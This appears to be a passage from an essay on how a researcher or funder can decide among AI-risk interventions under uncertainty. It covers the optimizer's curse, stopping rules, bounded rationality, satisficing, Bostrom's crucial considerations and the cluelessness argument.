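Both the spread of the options' true values and the spread of errors in the estimates are hard to find. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who co-wrote a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the spread of true values from the whole set of options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a related method reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and tests at Meta Platforms. But AI-risk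 interventions still lack past cases with known effects to check estimates against. Many estimates of their value also multiply several guesses together, such as the chance that a law passes and the chance that companies obey it. Errors in the guesses multiply too and can produce a heavy tail of their own, so an option that looks far better than the rest may be exceptionally good or badly overestimated.

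### Learning by doing the work

So far, comparing options and acting on them have competed for the same time, but in the multi-armed bandit problem, acting on an option is also how you learn about it. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about each machine by playing it. Trying an uncertain machine early is often worthwhile even if another looks slightly better, because the gambler can use what they learn in the many plays that remain.

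The researcher would give up only one unit a month in expectation by trying option B instead of working on A, but all ten by doing a full-time study. If running the campaign eventually showed for certain whether it worked, a trial would be worth doing for up to nearly 31 months, compared with 13.5 for a study.

But campaigning may not reveal whether it works. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, brings out the problem by considering risks that at first seem to have perhaps a 10% chance of leading to existential catastrophe by default. He argues that if we could get much clearer about such a risk, there is about a 90% chance that we would end up less worried. We should therefore expect to stay worried mostly about the risks we can't analyze.

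One reader likened this division of effort to a bandit problem. Someone replied that bandit problems treat learning about a risk and working on it as the same action, when in practice they are often separate. The reply gave the example of two slot machines that never show their payouts, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. The first has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it is worthless. If so, the player should keep playing the second, which has no markings, perhaps without ever finding out whether it pays.

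This is compatible with the optimizer's curse, even though the curse gives a reason to discount options that are hard to measure. Correcting for the curse pulls an option's high but noisy estimate back toward the average but not below it, and a careful investigation may well have put the option's rivals below the average.

Work on AI risk usually gives only partial feedback. An evaluator can see whether a company delays a model after a bad test result, and a campaigner can see whether ministers agree to meet, but neither can see whether a catastrophe has become less likely. A short trial can therefore show that an intervention fails at its first step, but early success is much weaker evidence that the intervention reduces risk.

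### Acting without a settled ranking

A funder who can't rank two interventions can back both. If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, backing both would only lower the expected value. A hundred researchers divided evenly between A and B would average 9.5 units each per month, compared with 10 if they all worked on A.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that regulation will turn out to be what matters and a 40% chance that alignment research will. If returns diminish so that each doubling of the money spent on the right one adds the same amount of value, the best split matches the probabilities, with 60% going to regulation and 40% to alignment research. If the funder couldn't decide between 50% and 60% and split the money evenly, the expected loss would be equivalent to losing 2% of the budget. A long debate about which figure is right would probably cost more than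 that.

Finding out for certain which option matters would still be worth up to 49% of the budget. So spreading the money weakens the case for refining a rough estimate, but there is still a strong case for an inquiry that could settle the question. The 60/40 split depends on returns diminishing this quickly. If they diminish more slowly, the funder should put more than 60% into regulation.

People also diversify because they want to avoid achieving nothing. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes this motive from two other kinds of risk aversion: a wish to avoid the worst outcomes and a dislike of acting on poorly known probabilities. These can lead to different choices. A funder worried about making no difference might avoid a campaign that will probably fail, while one worried mainly about catastrophe might back it if it is the best hope of preventing one. Rethink Priorities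 doesn't defend any particular split of resources between causes.

Spreading grants across AI-risk interventions protects against failure less than the number of grants might suggest. *Doing Prioritization Better* notes that interventions in the same cause are likely to succeed or fail together. Evaluations, security work and regulation could all come too late if dangerous systems arrive two years earlier than expected. One intervention can also hinder another, for instance if a campaign for a ban makes companies less willing to give evaluators access to their models.

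A single researcher has much less reason to diversify than a large funder. The funder can put so much money into one intervention that the next dollar does noticeably less good, but one more person in a field of hundreds hardly changes the value of the next hour of work there. To split her time between two interventions, she would also have to learn two jobs. Suppose each takes a year to learn, and she produces nothing while learning. If she spends 36 months on one, she gets 24 productive months. If she splits them evenly, she gets six in each job, or 12 in total. She would usually do better to specialize, and the field can still diversify because different people choose different interventions.

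Funders also have to learn about each new area, because somebody must be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. *Doing Prioritization Better* counts about 25 people at Open Philanthropy who mainly make grants on global catastrophic risks, which is enough to cover several kinds of work. A donor with $50,000 and a few free evenings is in much the same position as the researcher, unless she gives through a fund that spreads her money across areas.

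## Stopping rules and the regress of deciding how to decide

The researcher with 36 months could spend up to 9.1 of them on an inquiry that is 80% accurate. To work that out, she needed a prior for option B and an estimate of the inquiry's accuracy. Finding those takes time too, and she would need further estimates to decide how much time to spend on them. If she may stop thinking only once she has calculated that more thought isn't worth the time, she also has to decide when to stop calculating. The same rule requires another calculation for that decision, and so on without end.

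### Hamlet's problem

In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (1989) uses the name "Hamlet's problem" for the question of how people can tell that they have thought enough and should act. To stop reasoning at the best moment, a person seems to need a second level of reasoning about the first, and then a third to find the best moment to stop the second.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) writes the regress as algebra. Let U(π) be the value of a policy, or plan, π. Someone who could think without effort would pick the policy with the highest U(π). Someone for whom thinking takes effort might instead try to maximize U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the effort of evaluating the policy. But if we write U′(π) for U(π) − C(π), the new task is to maximize U′(π), which has the same form as the old one. Evaluating U′ also takes effort, with its own penalty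 C′(π), so they ought to maximize U′(π) − C′(π), and the steps repeat.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem at each level is also typically harder than the one below it. The researcher's original question was whether evaluations or a campaign would do more good. To find the best way to answer it, she would have to know how long each possible inquiry would take and what it might reveal, and she probably knows less about that than about campaigns.

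In practice, everyone stops at some level. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) therefore treats the puzzle as how to explain what would make stopping at a finite level rational. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) presents it as a problem for any theory of rational choice that accounts for people's cognitive limits.

Two mathematical results show that the levels can at least be consistent with one another. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, follows the regress through infinitely many levels and beyond, and arrives at a consistent model of someone who picks the option that seems best to her, with every way of thinking further among her options. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, considers someone unsure which decision theory to follow and which theory to use for choosing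 among decision theories. Under certain conditions, her assessments of each option converge on a definite value as she accounts for successive levels of doubt. Neither result saves the researcher any time, though, if she has to work through the levels herself.

### When to stop sampling

If the penalty for each step of thinking and the quality of the evidence are known, the stopping problem has an exact solution. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) studies a program that predicts which of two things will happen, such as a share price rising or falling. Each step of deliberation subtracts a fixed amount from the program's score and yields one piece of evidence for one outcome or the other. The program can stop at any point, up to a limit of 29 steps. It then gains 1 if its prediction is right and loses 1 if it is wrong.

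A beta distribution represents the program's belief about the probability of the first outcome. It has two counts, written Beta(α, β). Evidence for the first outcome adds one to α, and evidence for the second adds one to β. The program's estimate of the probability of the first outcome is α/(α + β). It starts at Beta(1, 1), where every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible and the estimate is one half. Ignoring costs for the moment, the expected reward changes like this:

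1. If the program stops at once, it has an even chance of being right, so its expected reward is 0.
2. After one sample, the belief is Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 2). Either way the program will be right with probability 2/3, and its expected reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
3. A second sample agrees with the first with probability 2/3. The chance of being right is then 3/4, for an expected reward of 1/2. If the samples disagree, the evidence is tied and the expected reward falls to 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, exactly what it was before.
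4. After a tie, the program can take a third sample. That gives it a 3/5 chance of being right and an expected reward of 1/5. The average over both cases is now 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.4.

So continuing after the first sample adds 0.4 − 1/3 = 1/15 to the expected reward. The program always takes the second sample and takes the third with probability 1/3, for an average of 4/3 additional samples. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if each sample reduces the reward by less than 1/15 ÷ 4/3 = 0.05.

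A program that looks only one step ahead would miss this. It takes the first sample and then stops, however small the penalty for a second, because the second adds nothing by itself. With a penalty of 0.02 per sample, it scores about 0.31 on average, while the plan with the tie-breaker scores about 0.35. Plans that can run longer score higher still.

Callaway and colleagues note that looking one step ahead works well when each step adds less than the one before, but leads to too little thought otherwise. In their example, an emergency manager is deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. Evacuation costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a badly hit city costs 20. The manager initially thinks the city has a 10% chance of being badly hit, which gives leaving people there an expected cost of 2, so she plans to evacuate. In their model, one reassuring simulation would cut the probability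 to 5%. The two choices would then have the same expected cost, so a single simulation is worth nothing to her. Two reassuring simulations would cut the probability to about 3.3%, and leaving people where they are would then have the lower expected cost.

The researcher can make the same mistake. Suppose she starts out undecided about campaigning, and then a former diplomat tells her that an international agreement is feasible. A second opinion could at most leave her undecided again, so one more conversation doesn't look worth having, even though two more could reverse her view.

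To get around this, Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of another step by weighing the gain from taking one more step and then stopping, the gain from learning everything, and the cost. The program learned the weights from practice. In the prediction task, it came within 5.2% of the optimal score at every cost they tried. It beat the one-step rule by 20% on average.

They also tested it on two harder tasks: dividing thinking among two to five options before choosing one, and planning a sequence of actions. The table gives average scores after subtracting a penalty for thinking.

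| Rule for stopping | Choosing among options | Planning (per action) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large problems |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Look one step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always think as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Thinking for as long as possible did much worse than stopping too early, but this result depends on the penalties tested for each step of thinking. When the penalty was close to zero, the learned rule had no clear advantage over maximum deliberation. The tasks were also all small and artificial. The program was given the penalty for each step and the way the evidence bore on the answer. It also got a score after each of thousands of practice rounds, and nobody choosing between evaluations and a campaign has had that kind of practice.

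### Counting the cost of thinking

I. J. Good's type II rationality means making the choice with the highest expected value after accounting for the time and effort spent deliberating. The optimal policy in the prediction task meets this standard, but the experimenters found it for the program by working backward from the last possible step. They didn't count that work as part of the program's deliberation.

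Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that type II rationality leaves out the work of deciding what to compute. A type II rational chess program with a time limit for each move must examine whichever series of positions leads to the best move it could find within the limit. Working out which series that is may take far more computation than finding the move. Good proposed a simple procedure for chess that was nearly practical but far from optimal. If only the present move counts, it is hard to see how a type II rational program could justify using this procedure.

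Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that the difficulty is general. They consider three tasks:

- Dividing thinking time among several separate problems. This is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a feasible time, and most computer scientists expect that there isn't one. It is easy if returns to thinking always diminish, but often they don't.
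- Deciding which of several options to examine next. This is NP-hard, or at least as difficult, even if each option needs only one simple test.
- Choosing which questions to ask in order to find out what situation you are in. This is PSPACE-hard in general, which is probably worse.

In their example of the first task, a newspaper company has until 5am to improve the delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing time, it does best to spend three on one city and two on another, but with six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city.

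Conitzer and Sandholm say their results are not an argument against reasoning about reasoning. The results concern the worst cases. A person with four options and a few possible inquiries could work through the combinations on paper. Her bigger problem is not knowing what numbers to put in.

In another of their examples, a robot comes to a gap in the floor, which could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and it will be destroyed if it guesses wrong. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other single test could settle the matter. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and use the result to choose the second test. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests there is time for. Similarly, a researcher who can talk to only one expert should look for someone who might settle the question, while one with time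 for five can start with someone who knows whom to ask.

Under type II rationality, the researcher should estimate what she would gain and lose by an inquiry, and go ahead if the gain is larger. A rough estimate is often enough. A three-month inquiry that is 80% accurate is worth doing at any prior between 0.2 and 0.4, so once she is fairly sure that hers lies in that range, a more exact figure wouldn't change what she does next. At a prior of 0.1 no inquiry of this kind would be worth doing, so whether her prior might be that low deserves more of her attention than whether it is 0.3 or 0.35.

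### Judging the whole procedure

Russell and Subramanian propose a different standard, bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the situations it will face. This standard applies to the program as a whole, so a bounded-optimal program may waste some steps and make mistakes that a longer calculation would have avoided. They contrast such programs with ones that always find the right answer eventually, such as a chess program that might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

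The designer of a decision procedure works out in advance how to decide. Somebody still has to choose the procedure and could go on comparing procedures forever, but the time spent choosing is spread over every decision the procedure is used for. If a funder makes 100 grant decisions a year and spends 160 hours designing a way to make them, the design time comes to 1.6 hours per decision in the first year, and less if the procedure stays in use longer. A researcher who will choose an intervention only once would spend all the design time on that one choice.

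Callaway and colleagues suggest that their method will help most when the same kind of problem keeps coming up and each step of ordinary thinking takes a lot of computation. Both were true in a second version of the tornado problem, with 10 or 30 cities and 24 hours to decide. Each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while choosing the next one took a few thousandths of a second. Even allowing 3.6 seconds per choice, the program ran at most one fewer simulation because of the time spent choosing, and it made better evacuation decisions than a program that divided simulations evenly among the cities. The comparison leaves out the time spent on training.

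The best procedure may be one that nobody would defend on principle. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A funder of AI safety work might spend at most a day on any grant under $50,000, ask for a second opinion on larger ones, and decide on every application within six weeks. The funder would reject some good applications under these rules, but should change the rules only if another set would do better across all applications, counting staff time.

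To find that out, the funder would need to know which grants reduced risk, and the feedback on that is poor. But it can record how often some steps in its procedure change a decision. If second opinions changed one decision in a hundred last year, the funder has a reason to ask for fewer of them, but if they changed thirty in a hundred, it should perhaps ask for them on small grants as well.

A single researcher can apply the same idea to choices she makes repeatedly, such as which project to take up next. For a choice she will make only once or twice in her life, she might do better to borrow a procedure from people who have already made it. It would take a few days to ask ten of them how long they deliberated and whether the last month of deliberation changed anything.

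### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, described a much simpler procedure called satisficing. A person sets an aspiration level, looks at options until one meets it, and takes that one. She doesn't have to compare it with options she hasn't seen.

Satisficing therefore works even when the list of options is enormous. Ortega and colleagues simulated a search among a million policies, using a rule that accepts better policies with higher probability. The quality of the result depended on how demanding the rule was and how the policies' values were spread, but not on how many policies there were. A fixed aspiration level behaves the same way. In their simulation, the values ran from 0 to 1, and low values were more common than high ones. Someone who drew policies at random and accepted the first worth at least 0.9 would look at about 20 on average,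 or about 200 if she held out for 0.99.

The difficulty is in setting the level. Suppose the researcher has a long list of options, each worth somewhere between 0 and 20 units a month, with every value equally likely. By spending a month on one she can learn exactly what it is worth, and she can return to any she has already examined. She should stop if the best so far meets the level in this table:

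| Months left | Aspiration level (units a month) |
| --- | --- |
| 36 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 7.6 |

With 36 months left, about one option in five is good enough. The level an option must reach falls as time runs out, because she has fewer months to benefit from a better one. She can safely look only one month ahead, since that level never rises and her best option so far never gets worse. If one more month of searching isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later.

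But to calculate these levels she needs to know how the values are spread and how long each examination takes, and estimating these restarts the regress. She could pick a level by instinct instead, but if it is too low she will take almost the first option she sees, and if it is too high she will never stop. Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing the behavior of many people and organizations, but point out that it produced no general method for deciding how they should behave.

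Someone choosing an AI-risk intervention also can't observe whether an option is worth 15.8 units a month, so she could use conditions she can check. For example, she might take the first project where somebody with authority over a model's release has asked for the results, nobody else would do the work this year, and she already has most of the skills. If no project has met all three after two months, she could drop one of these conditions.

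She should be more careful about setting an aspiration level for her own confidence. If she resolves to keep thinking until she is 90% sure that a campaign beats evaluations, she may never get there. The stability of her confidence also matters. Beta(2, 1) and Beta(20, 10) both represent a probability of 2/3, but two contrary samples are enough to reverse the first, while reversing the second would require contrary samples to outnumber favorable ones by more than ten. This stability is usually called resilience. *Credal resilience* notes that information is usually worth more when resilience is low, because new evidence is more likely to change the belief. A researcher who has remained two-thirds sure through months of thought and a dozen conversations should probably act on that belief.

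### Job seekers who wanted the best

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) provides some evidence on what people gain and lose by holding out for the best. In November 2001, the researchers surveyed 548 students from 11 colleges and universities who were looking for jobs, and they surveyed them again in February and May 2002. In the first survey, the students rated how well statements about seeking the best described them, such as one about checking other radio stations even when fairly happy with the current one. The researchers called the half with the higher scores maximizers and the other half satisficers, and compared the two groups.

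| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted offer (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings about the search in November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |

The maximizers' salaries were 20% higher. Maximizing still predicted a higher salary after Iyengar and colleagues controlled for university rank, grades, subject, age and sex, and it predicted lower satisfaction even among people with the same salary. Maximizers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers, but they relied more on rankings, careers advice, family and comparisons with their peers, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in pay. They also fantasized more about jobs they weren't pursuing and more often wished they had pursued more options. These two habits accounted for the difference in satisfaction.

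The study compares people with different dispositions, who may also differ in ways that the researchers didn't measure, so it doesn't show that the same person would earn more by searching longer. Only 56% of the original group answered the last survey, and the salary and satisfaction analyses probably include about 125 people. The students rated their satisfaction before they started work, and pay is only one measure of a good job.

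A researcher who cares mainly about reducing risk might accept being less happy with her choice in exchange for 20% more impact. But salaries are easy to compare, and careers offices and peers know a lot about them. Nobody has comparably reliable information about which AI-risk intervention does the most good, so she could end up regretting her choice without having more impact. Regret could also lead her to leave early. If she left after 30 months instead of 36, an option that was 20% better would do no more good than a satisficer's choice would in the full 36 months. Whether maximizers do leave sooner is unknown, because the study didn't follow anyone into their job.

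### Stopping at a fixed level

Loui answers Hamlet's problem by accepting that the highest level of reasoning will be less than optimal. People may reason about their reasoning, and sometimes should, but "at some level, one has to take one's chances."

He treats every analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis might defeat. In his example, he must choose between renting an Alfa Romeo and an economy car, and there is a 40% chance that his department will pay. If he counts only the expense and the pleasure of driving, the Alfa is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units, and the economy car is worth 2. Once he considers how his chairman would react, the Alfa's value drops to 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8, and the economy car becomes the better choice. A further consideration could reverse the ranking again.

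Loui also imagines calling the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport for help. Raiffa tells him to stick to the important considerations, and Loui asks how important they have to be. One possible reply is to model the expected loss from leaving each consideration out, but that restarts the regress. Loui prefers the other reply, which is to start with whatever comes to mind and refine the model later.

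Loui assumes that deliberation stops when time runs out, and the person then does whatever looks best. He doesn't rely on arguments for acting now, because someone who found such an argument would have to decide whether to look for a counterargument. Ortega and colleagues end the regress similarly. In their model, an interruption comes at a moment the person can't foresee, so she needs to have a usable answer ready throughout.

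That suits someone at a rental desk, but a researcher choosing an AI-risk intervention can usually keep deliberating for another month without anyone stopping her, so she has to set a deadline herself or ask a colleague to set one.

She can choose the date roughly without losing much, as long as she limits the time she spends choosing it. Suppose she allows 90 days for comparing interventions, a tenth of that for deciding how to compare them, a tenth of that again for the level above, and so on. The fraction is arbitrary, but it keeps the total from exceeding 100 days, however many levels she adds.

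Setting the date too early or too late also reduces what she can expect to achieve, and one mistake may be worse than the other. If her three-month inquiry could have finished in two, she loses a month at 13.4 units, or about 3% of the 442 she expects. If she stops after two months and the inquiry is only 60% accurate by then, she can expect 34 months at 10.8 units, or 367, which is 17% less. With figures like these she should set the date a little late, unless the third month would add almost nothing to the inquiry's accuracy, in which case she should set it early.

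When the date comes, she takes whichever option looks best, even if she thought of a new objection that morning. She can write the objection down for the next time she reviews the choice.

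## Arguments that keep reversing the conclusion

A researcher who stops comparing interventions on a fixed date may come across a new argument the next day. Most new arguments make an option look slightly better or worse. A few reverse the choice, and sometimes another argument then restores the original one.

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a hiker working out exactly which way to head and how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. Then she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so her careful readings were worthless. Bostrom calls a discovery like this a crucial consideration, meaning an argument or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, not just adjust it. For someone who maximizes expected value, it radically changes the value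 of pursuing some broad goal, such as promoting a technology.

A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in alternating directions.

### Seven steps on nanotechnology

Bostrom asks whether people who care about humanity's future should support more funding for nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules. Some of the arguments he considers come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

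1. Fund it. It could improve medicine and manufacturing and provide clean energy.
2. Don't fund it. Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which might threaten humanity's existence.
3. Fund it. Somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Don't add funding. The responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers.
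5. Fund it now. Hardly anyone is preparing, and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. A project that starts early has less to build on and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare.
6. Oppose funding. Superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology wouldn't remove the dangers of superintelligence. Humanity will have to face both eventually, so nanotechnology should come later.
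7. Don't oppose funding. Opponents would make enemies of nanotechnology researchers, and other scientists might see them as anti-science. A small group has little influence on national funding anyway, so it would do better to befriend the researchers and encourage safeguards.

Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the ladder ends there.

He suggests that ladders are most likely when people try to do as much good as possible for everyone, however far in the future. Billions of people have learned a lot about how to have a healthy family and a successful career by trying, but nobody has had any feedback on how to benefit a civilization that spreads through space. The goal can also be hard to understand, for example if the universe might be infinite. And humanity may be near a turning point, close enough to see some of what will shape the future but not close enough to know what to do about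 it.

### A ladder on slowing AI

People concerned about AI risk have made enough arguments about slowing frontier development, the work on the most capable systems, to build a similar ladder:

1. Slow it down. Bostrom's best guess in 2014 was that AI should arrive a little later than it otherwise would. Larsen and colleagues argued that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year.
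2. Don't slow it down. If the most cautious companies slow down, a less cautious one could get ahead. Bostrom wanted the leading project to have a lead of many years, so that it could afford to slow down at the end and add safety measures.
3. Slow everyone down together. The ban on superintelligence that Tegmark supports would cover cautious and reckless companies alike.
4. Don't ban it. Tegmark's critic at OpenAI expected a ban to push development into secrecy.
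5. Slow down computer hardware instead. Bostrom thought that faster computers would bring AI sooner and let people build it without understanding much about what they were doing. Slower hardware should hold back secret projects too.
6. Don't slow down hardware. If another technology is about to destroy humanity, it might be better to gamble on getting AI as soon as possible. Bostrom raised this possibility himself, though he still favored slower hardware on balance.

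Some of these reversals happen only because "slowing AI" covers several proposals. Steps 3 and 5 each replace the previous proposal with one that avoids the latest objection. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty with inspections could skip the first three steps and ask whether inspectors would find secret projects, which she can gather evidence about. But step 6 applies to every way of slowing AI, and answering it would require her to compare AI with the other threats to humanity.

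### What a record of reversals shows

When arguments keep reversing the conclusion, more analysis might be valuable because the present conclusion could easily be wrong, or pointless because the next one will be no more stable. A simple model helps to separate the two cases.

Suppose a fixed number of considerations bear on a question. Each has a weight for or against, drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on zero. The right answer is the sign of the total weight, and a researcher answers with the sign of the total for the considerations she has seen. If she has seen a share *f* of them, her chance of being right is 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin √*f*.

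| Share of considerations seen | Chance that her conclusion is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 53% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 83% |

Going from five considerations to six raises her chance of being right by 1.8 percentage points if there are 20 in all, but by only 0.2 points if there are 1,000. Further analysis is therefore worth much more when few considerations remain, but she usually can't tell how many there are.

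In this model, reversals become rarer as considerations accumulate. The chance that the next consideration reverses the conclusion is 25% after the first, 15% after four and 6% after 25. A series of seven considerations that reverses the conclusion at every step, as in the nanotechnology ladder, would occur less than once in a thousand tries. A researcher who meets this pattern should therefore suspect that later considerations tend to outweigh all the earlier ones combined. If they do, her conclusion is little better than a coin toss until she reaches the last one.

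But Bostrom chose his examples to illustrate ladders, and anyone can turn a balanced list of arguments into a ladder by alternating the two sides. A better record would list arguments in the order the researcher encountered them. If none of the last dozen changed her choice, she has little reason to wait for another. If three of the last five reversed it, she should distrust her current conclusion, but keep deliberating only if she can name something that might settle the question.

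### Bostrom's partial remedies

Bostrom compares the problem to chess. No player can calculate every line to the end of the game, so a chess program searches perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then scores the position with a rough formula, such as counting the pieces and adding something for control of the center. He suggests that people who want to do good could likewise follow the arguments for a few steps and then score the result by "signposts".

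A good signpost lets people tell which actions move toward it, and they must have strong reasons to think that moving toward it is good. "Maximize expected value" doesn't meet the first requirement because it doesn't help anyone see which actions would do so. Getting more people into a room meets the first but not the second, since it is easy to see how to do it but hard to say whether it would be good. Bostrom's tentative signposts include international peace and faster progress on controlling AI. He couldn't tell whether economic growth was good or bad on balance.

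Chess programs get their formulas for evaluating positions from the experience of masters or from machine learning. Nobody has similar experience of reducing AI risk, so the signposts are much less reliable than those formulas. But they still give the researcher a point at which to stop deliberating. If both of her options would plausibly help people control AI, she can compare how much they help without first working out what happens to civilization afterwards.

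For people who suspect that they are still missing crucial considerations, Bostrom also offers some partial remedies.

He advises against acting hastily, especially when the action can't be undone. The researcher could leave an evaluation program after six months and lose little, while a public campaign might permanently damage her relations with AI companies. That favors starting with evaluations, unless governments will consider an agreement only this year. In that case, missing the chance would be irreversible too.

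He also proposes more analysis as a remedy, and gives this as his reason for doing the kind of work he does. He wants people to collect fragments as well as complete arguments, since an intriguing idea that changes nothing by itself may matter a great deal when combined with another. This suits a research institute better than one person with 36 months, because it may take years for somebody to find a use for a fragment.

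Bostrom also thinks that expected values probably change less than they seem to when a radical new argument appears. Suppose the researcher values evaluations at 10 units a month and a campaign at 9, and a new argument suggests that the campaign is worth 18. If she moves only halfway toward the new figure, she values the campaign at 13.5 and still switches. She would stay with evaluations only if she moved less than one-ninth of the way. Smaller updates therefore do little to prevent switching between close options, though they could stop her from abandoning an option that was well ahead.

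She should also shrink them in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the arguments. If she starts at zero and moves halfway toward each new verdict, an argument for +10 followed by an argument for −10 leaves her at −2.5, while the opposite order leaves her at +2.5. She should instead keep a list of the arguments, discount the weight of each, and then add them up.

Some crucial considerations are moral, such as whether insects or processes inside an AI system matter. For these, Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, and the person does what they agree on. This would stop one surprising argument within one theory from determining everything she does. It helps less with the ladder of arguments about slowing AI. The reversals there come from disagreements about how companies and governments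 will behave, and most of the delegates would be equally unsure about that.

Someone whose conclusion keeps reversing can also give more weight to near-term and convenient goals. In Bostrom's example, a person who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might follow her selfish side until her altruistic reasoning settles. An AI researcher might similarly favor evaluations that stop criminals from misusing today's models, since she can see some of the benefit. But this partly changes her goal. If she cares mainly about preventing human extinction, the visible benefit is a reason to do the work only if the work also reduces that risk, or if she has given up on working out what does.

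Finally, Bostrom recommends building civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining power and more on using it well. This emphasis matters because general improvements can backfire. He imagines an administrator who saves everybody time by creating a mailing list for a university's computer science department. The main effect on the world might be to speed up AI, so she may have done more harm than good in expectation. A training program for AI safety researchers could also backfire if many graduates went on to make AI systems more capable. Bostrom still thinks building capacity is a reasonable guess, but accepts that another crucial consideration could show it to be wrong.

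### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about effective altruism, doubts that remedies of this kind are enough. His argument starts from unawareness: people haven't conceived of many of the outcomes that matter, and grasp others only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous range of futures, some much worse than others. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, concludes that the usual expected-value calculation is ill-suited to comparing plans by their total consequences. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

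1. To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, who could add up every consequence, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in favor of A isn't enough.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect a higher, a lower or an equal value for A. She shouldn't invent a precise number, or force herself to make a best guess.
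3. Our understanding of the total consequences is that coarse for any pair of actions.

The conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. This is the strongest form of cluelessness, the inability to say whether an action's long-term effects are good or bad on balance.

A modest advantage in the consequences the researcher can describe doesn't show which option is better when the remaining consequences are much more uncertain. Suppose the consequences she can describe favor a campaign over evaluations by 3 units a month, and any figure from −20 to +20 is a reasonable estimate of the difference the rest make. The campaign's total advantage then lies anywhere from −17 to +23. If she finds more evidence for the campaign and raises the 3 to 6, the range becomes −14 to +26, and she still can't say which option is better.

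In support of the third premise, DiGiovanni argues that people have only a shallow understanding of how superintelligence or space colonization would go. The possibilities they have considered may also be a biased sample, because people tend to think of the ones they find interesting. And effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad, which suggests that there are more to find.

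None of this implies that nothing matters. DiGiovanni thinks a person can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, even if the total consequences give her no guidance.

### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Some critics reply that since nobody knows whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall, the good and the bad should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consequence would change our beliefs about the others and break the symmetry. This answer isn't decisive on its own, because tossing a coin also breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, and it was still right to give each a probability of one half beforehand.

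The philosopher Hilary Greaves draws a distinction that supports him better. In *simple* cluelessness, a person has no evidence either way. If she helps an elderly woman across the street, she may disturb traffic and so change who is conceived that day. This could cause or prevent the birth of a future dictator, and she has no more reason to expect one than the other. In *complex* cluelessness, she has evidence on both sides and doesn't know how to weigh it. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, note that the problem is often that we can say too much about the future effects, and that it would be surprising if they balanced exactly. Slowing AI looks like a case of complex cluelessness, since each step of the ladder gives some evidence for one side.

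Other critics argue that our intuitions about which action is better must be at least slightly more accurate than chance, which would be enough to guide our choice. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence of this. Forecasters' success with near-term events is weak evidence for it, while our biases are evidence against it, and he sees no principled way to weigh one against the other.

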